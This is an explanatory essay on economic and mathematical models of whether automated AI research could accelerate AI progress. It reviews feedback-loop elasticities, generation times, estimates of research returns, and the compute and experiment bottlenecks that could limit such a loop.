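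Elasticities can also fall as the loop runs, which would produce the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process needs ten times less compute, the total falls to 55% of what it was. If it needs a thousand times less, the total is still just over 50%. Overall efficiency can never more than double, so the total elasticity could start above one and end up well below it. The same thing happens if an algorithm is already close to its ceiling. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

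A measured total above one shows only that progress is accelerating now. The acceleration might stop a few doublings later.

### Loops that are weak alone

The discussion so far has assumed that only algorithms improve and the supply of chips is fixed. But AI could also help design better chips, and better chips would run more AI researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when progress in one kind of research speeds up progress in others.

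Their condition uses a grid of elasticities, or matrix, with a row and a column for each kind of technology. Here is one for software and chips, again with invented numbers:

| | Speeds up software research by | Speeds up chip research by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1% better chips | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Neither technology can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than one. If only software improved, its growth rate would keep falling, and the same is true of chips. But if both improve by 1%, software research speeds up by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, and so does chip research. Both growth rates then rise, and each technology follows the same path as the loop with *p* = 1.1.

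The 1.1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which here is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a set of percentage gains when it leaves their proportions unchanged. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above one, whatever the number of sectors. Cutting the cross-effects from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers it to 0.9, and the gains in every sector shrink toward zero.

With only two sectors, each too weak alone, growth accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the amounts by which the sectors fall short of one. Here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is more than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so growth accelerates. The condition also means that each sector must help the other. If better chips greatly sped up software research but better software did nothing for chip research, one cross-effect would be zero and so would the product. Software would improve faster for a while, but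 the two sectors together would not sustain an acceleration.

Money can close a loop in the same way. More capable AI earns more, and the earnings buy more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen inside a single company, long before it shows up in national output. The loop can work even if algorithms don't improve. This broadens the idea of self-sustaining acceleration, because compute is no longer an outside input once AI's earnings pay for it.

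Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automate all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The small share needed outside software is consistent with the matrix, where a modest cross-effect can push two weak loops past the threshold. But nobody has yet seen automation advance that fast, so the simulation is better evidence that the loops matter jointly than that the six-year estimate is right.

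*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain an acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. It rates an acceleration as more likely still with all three together. These probabilities are judgements rather than calculations, and they don't indicate how fast progress would be. Producing more chips, the loop with the highest probability, requires factories that take years to build.

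### The time it takes to go around

An elasticity doesn't measure delay. In the equations above, every tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, somebody has to find an improvement, build it into a new model, train that model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease. Ord argues that the generation time determines whether growth to infinity is possible.

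Ord points out that in d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote, but that this results from raising *A* to a power. If the speed were instead proportional to *A* × log(*A*), growth would be doubly exponential, which is far faster than exponential, yet *A* would be finite at every date. This might happen if *A* counted AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the community grew. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred this form because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

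Such cases are rare exceptions in the smooth equations, but they become normal once the loop takes time. Suppose that each generation takes six months, and that AI doubles its efficiency in the first generation, quadruples it in the second, and multiplies it by 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. After two years, efficiency has risen more than 32,000-fold. The average doubling time within a generation has fallen from six months to less than one, and it will keep falling towards zero. But efficiency will always be finite, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

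The only way around this is for the generations themselves to get shorter, and to do so fast enough. Ord proves that *A* goes to infinity in finite time if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they add up to one year. Capability can then grow without limit within that year even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount. If the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total grows without limit. Only a finite number of generations then fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite however much each generation improves on the last.

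The oldest model of this kind happens to meet Ord's condition. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He argued that once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as human ones, the halving would take only two years. Ord's version of the idea then lets the researchers run on the computers they have improved. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

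2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed would become infinite four years after the start. This scenario has a growth exponent of *p* = 2, which requires that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). These assumptions are extremely generous, since it has taken more and more researchers to keep chips improving.

In Solomonoff's own, slightly different equations, a steady flow of money buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, they took about eleven. He didn't take the infinity literally either, and wrote that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid. But he thought a hundredfold growth in the scientific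 community within those eleven years was very likely.

The halving example changes if no generation can take less than three months, because training and testing a model takes that long. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but the fifth and every later doubling also take three months each. At the four-year mark, when speed would have become infinite without the minimum, it is 32 times the starting level.

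After that, growth is exponential, with a 16-fold gain every year, as long as each generation still brings one doubling. The faster researchers might find more than one doubling's worth of improvements in the three months. Growth would then remain faster than exponential, but still without a vertical asymptote.

Ord's claim that some minimum exists is hard to dispute. He points out that the loops differ enormously in length. It might take AI decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and months to improve pretraining. Rewriting the scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. But a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably soon run out of improvements, so the shortest loop can't sustain self-improvement alone.

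The theorem doesn't provide a useful speed limit. Doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain per year, while doubling every week would multiply the starting level by more than a million billion in a year. No real process would sustain that rate, but the limit would come from something other than the generation time. Ord's argument is useful in practice because it replaces a debate about infinity with the question of how short a generation can get, which laboratories could answer. He suggests requiring them to report their generation times.

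The objection also matters only late in the process. In the example with *p* = 1.1, the doubling time falls from six months to three over the first ten doublings, which raise efficiency a thousandfold. If a generation also takes three months by then, the smooth equation is no longer believable.

Ord expects roughly four phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. Then AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generations, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit, which might lie in the chips, the training data or neural networks themselves. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the acceleration to be temporary, but for different reasons.

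He doesn't find this especially reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

The *A* in these equations measures how efficiently AI systems can do research, and a thousandfold rise in *A* means a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and says there is still no proper model of an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do whatever helped most. The model is a lower bound only if the extra researchers have enough experiments to run and good enough judgement to choose them.

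When the equation's variable is intelligence itself, whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, a problem Chalmers raised. Ord shows that growth to infinity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening, though. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, that time becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean a model could do the kinds of tasks in METR's collection perfectly, at any length. It could still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples, or at anything else the tasks don't test.

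Algorithmic efficiency may have the same weakness. Unlimited efficiency would solve every problem that more computation can solve, but Ord doubts that even then today's training methods would produce a system that excels at tasks with no clean automatic score.

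## Estimates of the return to software research

Whether a fully automated loop would accelerate depends on whether the return to research, *r*, is above 1. As long as efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates:

*r* = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

The natural logarithm, ln, converts a growth factor such as "three times a year" into a rate that one can add and divide. If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, *r* is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort also triples, *r* is 1, which is the threshold.

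The growth rates of efficiency and research effort are both hard to observe. Efficiency gains are estimated as the improvement left after accounting for extra training compute, so any error in measuring compute or capability carries into the estimate. Research effort includes people, experiments and, recently, AI systems, and the companies publish little about any of them.

### How fast algorithms improve

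Many estimates of *r* for language models assume that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. This figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining. Ho's 2026 post for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the factor a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is now a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

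Researchers get these numbers in two main ways. One is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it, and measure how fast the compute they needed fell. Usually only a handful of models are suitable, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

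The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date. This uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Estimates also vary widely with the method used, and a 2025 study by Ho and other colleagues produced central estimates of 6, 10 and 20 times a year from three methods.

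Some of the measured gain may not come from better algorithms. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so the measured efficiency gain is huge. Better training data also raise measured efficiency, and Epoch AI suspects that they account for most of the progress.

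Other estimates are lower than Ho's. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others that puts progress in pretraining at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times at the frontier, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that software efficiency doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. This figure is a compromise between estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight months and that the cost of running models halves every 3.6 months. The fall in running costs also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

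The estimate of "several times a year" is reasonably safe, but a more exact figure isn't. Replacing a threefold yearly gain with a tenfold one would roughly double *r*, because *r* depends on the logarithm of the gain and ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. Epoch AI overstates the effect when it says *r* should rise several-fold. A doubling would still matter because so many estimates are close to the threshold.

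### Chess engines and published papers

The most careful estimates of *r* come from software that is not expected to build its own successor. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's equation to several kinds of software. Their best data are on Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess engine. They measured output by converting the engine's rating gains from 2013 to 2024 into the increase in computing speed that would have improved its play by the same amount. They measured input by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on proposed changes.

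Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the simple ratio of the two gives an *r* of 2.4. But the ratio is reliable only when growth is steady, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore also fitted a version of the equation that allows for random fluctuations and jumps. That version gives an *r* of 0.83, below the threshold that the simple ratio exceeds.

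For four other fields, the researchers knew only the average rate of improvement over a period. They counted the people publishing papers on each subject and used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it to fit the data.

| Field | Simple ratio | Fitted *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
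| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The logic-problem solvers have the highest *r* because their efficiency grew quickly relative to the number of people working on them. Their efficiency took two years to double, while computer vision, the fastest field, took nine months. But the simple ratios imply that the number of authors grew by only about 9% a year for the solvers, against nearly 90% for computer vision (arithmetic).

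All but one of these ranges include values both above and below 1, and even the standard error for chess is too large to rule out 1. The results for the four fields without a detailed record also depend heavily on the starting assumptions, because each uses only one observation. The central estimates of λ, the gain from having more researchers at once, run from about 1.3 to 2.1 in these four fields, although duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below.

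A long record doesn't necessarily make these estimates more precise. Erdil and colleagues also re-examined 66 years of data on productivity and research in the whole American economy, the basis of a well-known result that ideas are getting harder to find. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that the yearly figures contain only about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If one assumes some effect, the estimate of *r* is about 0.25, far below the estimates for most software.

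Forethought gives most weight to the result for computer vision, the closest of these fields to modern AI models, and concludes that *r* is probably above 1. This is a fair reading of the central values, but the evidence is not strong because the whole calculation depends on counting authors, which may be a poor measure of the effort behind the progress.

### Research that the input data leave out

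In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill first estimated *r* for language models from the number of papers on language processing. The central value was higher than for computer vision, and the entire 90% range was above 1. But language models also benefit from research on other subjects, which this count leaves out. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, uses residual connections, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, which draw heavily on computer vision research. Adding every computer vision paper would overcount, since most of them did nothing for language models.

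Ho and Whitfill then used data from inside one company, OpenAI, where compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025. Compute took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight in measuring research effort. By that measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency grew threefold, which makes *r* about 0.96 (calculated from their figures).

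This measure leaves out researchers at universities and other companies, although OpenAI builds on their ideas. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so a measure that included them would show slower growth in effort. The same efficiency gains would then correspond to a smaller increase in effort, which implies a higher *r*. By this argument, estimates from company data are too low.

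Ho and Whitfill also give a reason to think the bias is small. Ideas from outside the major companies may be less useful, because nobody has shown that they work at the scale of a frontier model. Choosing what to count is hardest in a young field, where the number of specialists can grow much faster than the wider field they came from. The problem also arises with Stockfish, whose developers can borrow ideas from anyone who writes game-playing programs.

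Even with Ho and Whitfill's adjustment, the measure omits spending on data. If most progress comes from better data, as Ho now suspects, the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on it should also count as research effort. If that spending grew faster than staff and compute, the true *r* would be lower.

Ho and Whitfill's largest correction concerns compute. AI systems could multiply the number of researchers, but with a fixed stock of chips they couldn't multiply the compute for experiments. If research labour has a third of the weight in total research effort, doubling it raises that effort by only about 26%. On this assumption, Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate of *r* by three before comparing it with 1, and all the estimates fall below that threshold. Even with Ho's tenfold efficiency growth, the estimate from OpenAI's data would be about 2, which falls to 0.67 when divided by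 three. How much a shortage of experiments holds back research is a separate dispute, but it may matter more than all the arguments about counting papers.

### How large a jump

Progress could be fast at first even if *r* is below 1. Forethought supposes that efficiency is doubling every month when AI systems first take over all the research, because so many of them would be working at once. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the one before, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in under three months (arithmetic). Both examples assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so they probably overstate how much the doubling time would change.

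Most of the damage or benefit in the first year could therefore come from the initial burst, whether *r* is above or below 1. The value of *r* matters more for what happens afterwards.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden replace single values with ranges. They run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the resulting path. The draws are log-uniform, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. They allow efficiency to rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches a limit, and describe this as 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress.

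The size of the possible jump thus depends mostly on the assumed limit. Nobody has measured that limit, and the top of the range is ten billion times the bottom. The conversion into years uses a recent growth rate of about tenfold a year for "effective compute", which combines better algorithms with more training compute. At the threefold yearly rate for algorithms alone, the same jump would be about 13 to 34 years' worth of progress (arithmetic).

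Ho is more doubtful about such jumps, mainly because he expects a shortage of compute to hold back progress. Epoch AI reports his guess of about a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year, which is still high for such an extreme outcome.

### A calibration for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues try to find out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. People still do much of the research, so *r* alone can't settle this. They multiply three quantities:

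loop strength = *r* × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms)

As before, the loop sustains an acceleration if the result is above 1.

They set *r* to 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort are both tripling every year. They base the figure for effort on staff at the leading laboratories, which has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has been growing about 3.3-fold. The spending shares are unknown. Inference compute for research also complicates the estimate, because it probably grew little until coding agents became common but has grown very fast since. Counting it fully would raise the growth of effort and lower *r*.

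The last quantity is 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, the same slope as the 4.5 points per doubling of training compute given earlier. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as the same proportional increase in compute.

If *r* is 1, the loop reaches the threshold if one ECI point adds 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. At Anthropic, the loop would reach it if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made research about 15% more productive.

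To see whether a point is worth that much, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. When the older model came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in a survey. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives:

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

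That is well below 15%, so by this estimate the loop isn't yet sustaining an acceleration. But the match between uplift and points is loose. Anthropic published the survey with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose score may differ from Opus 4.8's.

### How easily the verdict changes

The calibrated loop strength is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56 (arithmetic). The verdict flips if *r* is above about 1.8 and everything else stays the same, which requires efficiency to grow about sevenfold a year. Ho's best guess of tenfold would make *r* about 2.1 and take the loop past the threshold. If the true uplift is twofold instead of fourfold, the loop falls back below it:

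| Efficiency growth per year | Uplift over 16 points | *r* | Loop strength (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 2.1 | 0.59 |

With a twofold uplift, the efficiency growth needed to reach the threshold would be almost 50-fold a year, which is at the very top of Ho's 80% interval. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

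Changing only the growth rate of efficiency may also overstate the rise in *r*. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold gain, tenfold annual growth would add about 15 ECI points a year from better algorithms alone. Yet Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, and some of those may have come from extra training compute. Ho says that recent capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, so the two figures might be consistent. But if efficiency is growing faster than people thought, each gain may be worth fewer points, which would cancel some or all of the rise in *r*. The calibration depends on how many points better algorithms add each year, however one measures efficiency.

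The amount of research effort that each point adds is more uncertain, and no similar check limits the estimate. The survey asked about people's work, but research also needs compute for experiments. If labour has a third of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold uplift in labour multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6. Loop strength would then be about 0.19, or 0.39 with tenfold efficiency growth (arithmetic).

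Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. The condition for acceleration depends on what the next point adds, and coding agents have improved a lot since early 2025. If the whole fourfold uplift came in the last eight points, each of those added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak is the most reasonable one on these figures, but it could be outdated within a few model releases.

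## Compute, experiments and other limits on the loop

If AI systems did all the research and nothing else held them back, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This calculation, from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), uses Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, 1.2 to 1.9. But applying Ho and Whitfill's threefold correction for a fixed stock of chips eliminates the acceleration.

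Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Research labour could therefore rise a thousandfold while the compute for testing ideas barely grew. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this mismatch one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

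### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

If a laboratory gets ten times as much research labour but no more compute for experiments, the effect depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The higher σ is, the more easily extra of one input makes up for a lack of the other.

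The usual formula for combining the inputs is:

effort = [*w* × *E*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *w*) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

*E* is experimental compute, *L* is labour, and both start at 1. If the laboratory spends its money sensibly, the weight *w* is compute's share of the research budget. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of two-thirds, the formula gives these results (arithmetic):

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
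|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 2.96 | 126 | none |

The first tenfold increase in labour makes a fairly modest difference in every row. The thousandfold increase separates them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the loop when chips stay fixed. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually do almost everything, so the loop accelerates when *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* times labour's weight must be above 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divide by three. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as the field advances. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

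Even with a ceiling, research effort can rise in a large burst, by about fivefold at σ = 0.8. The ceiling also depends on the starting point. If one slow researcher had today's chips, the formula with σ = 0.5 and the same weights would imply that hiring everyone else in the field raises research effort by at most half, which is absurd. A laboratory that short of people would need a much higher weight on labour. Today's laboratories might be somewhat short of people too, since OpenAI's compute grew much faster than its staff between 2022 and 2025.

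### What the laboratories' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff as computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, and wages from financial statements where possible and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites.

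They ran the analysis in two ways. The first treats research compute as an ordinary input and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest model, so it divides research compute by training compute. This gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. That result means that labour is nearly useless without more experiments.

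The same history supports both answers because the price of compute fell while models grew. Companies spent a larger share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, which is what we would expect if it could replace people. But an experiment at the scale of a frontier model got more expensive, even relative to wages, and companies still spent a larger share on experiments, which is what we would expect if people couldn't work without them.

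Neither version is convincing. If the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but doing so changes it completely. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but one check, which uses a different measure of compute prices, lowers the first estimate to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore constant in their data by assumption, which makes it hard to learn how companies trade off people against experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

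Later estimates also show how much "training" and "research" overlap. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. It started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and a further amount on research compute, which Epoch AI put at $2 billion. The final runs cost only about $500 million, so most of the "training" budget must have gone to other work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

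The remaining 77% to 90% includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, three companies with very different budgets all spent most of their research compute on exploratory work. This shows that experiments are valuable with the current mix of people and chips, but it doesn't show how many experiments a thousand times more thought could replace.

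AI systems that do research also need the same chips as their experiments, so running more of them leaves less compute for testing their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, and OpenAI didn't give its current size.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

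The most obvious response to a compute shortage is to run smaller experiments. If experiments using a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve the method.

A fixed gain of this kind helps only once, though. Whitfill and Wu show that it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, however large it is. To get past the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, for example by learning as much next year from experiments at a ten-thousandth of full scale as they do this year from experiments at a thousandth.

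Another answer is to choose experiments better. Chan and colleagues cite work in which a language model was, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. If one experiment in twenty works now, raising that to one in five would quadruple the successes from the same chips. Avoiding failures could increase successes at most twentyfold in this example, but better researchers might also find ideas that are more valuable when they work.

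Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. But researchers usually want to know what will improve the next model, and if a laboratory trains each model with as much compute as it can, testing ideas at full size never takes less compute.

Nobody outside the companies can tell to what extent these answers hold. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. This would measure substitution between researchers and compute far more directly than past wages and chip prices do.

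### Algorithms that work best at scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas show their value only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence that this has been true when they tried to explain Ho's 2024 estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They first took a small Transformer and replaced its modern components, one at a time, with older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

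Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a fairly easy target for the loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the large training runs of 2023, the switch to an early form of the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and that advantage also grew with scale. With the smaller improvements included, the total reduction was a factor of 3,360.

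These two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. So most of the estimated progress came from changes whose value increased with compute.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise even if nobody discovers anything. Suppose research had stopped once the Transformer existed, but companies had kept training larger models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown every year, and anyone comparing new models with LSTMs would have reported steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a recent variety of Transformer. As training runs get larger, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

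Some of the efficiency growth used to estimate *r* came from larger training runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that part of the growth, so the true return for a software-only loop would be lower than the historical ratio.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an equation in which *T* is training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, does not increase capability until the laboratory gets more compute.

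But they also offer the best reply, which is that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to get larger. They had little reason to look for methods that would get more from a fixed amount of compute. A company that couldn't buy more chips, or an AI told to improve itself on the chips it had, would search for different algorithms. Economists call this directed technical change.

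This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. Academic researchers have always had small budgets, which gave them good reason to look for these algorithms, yet progress in small models has been only about 1.5-fold a year. However, a frontier laboratory whose compute stopped growing could still test ideas at scales that academics have never been able to afford.

The study's largest model had 29 million weights, and the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating far beyond that. The study also leaves a 6.5-fold gap to Ho's estimate, and it doesn't cover post-training or anything after 2023. But its method is somewhat encouraging for anyone short of compute, because Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's growing advantage by comparing tiny models of several sizes. An AI doing research could do the same, though it would still need a large run to confirm that the trend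 continues.

### The part that stays slow

Even unlimited experiments wouldn't help with work that only people can do. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when a share *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

If AI does 90% of research ten times faster, research as a whole goes 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, research would go only ten times faster, which is the limit Thorstad gave. Automating 99% would raise the limit to 100 times.

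The law assumes that every part of the job is necessary in a fixed amount. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this by letting a surplus of one task partly make up for a shortage of another. People also move onto the tasks that AI can't do. With unlimited AI labour, research capacity then rises by at most:

1 / (1 − *f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures substitution between research tasks, not between labour and compute, and is below 1. If σ is close to zero, automating 90% of tasks can speed up research at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, which still makes tasks fairly poor substitutes, the limit is 100-fold. The limit also rises whenever AI learns to do another task, so the best response to Amdahl's law is to keep automating tasks. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would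 slow everything else.

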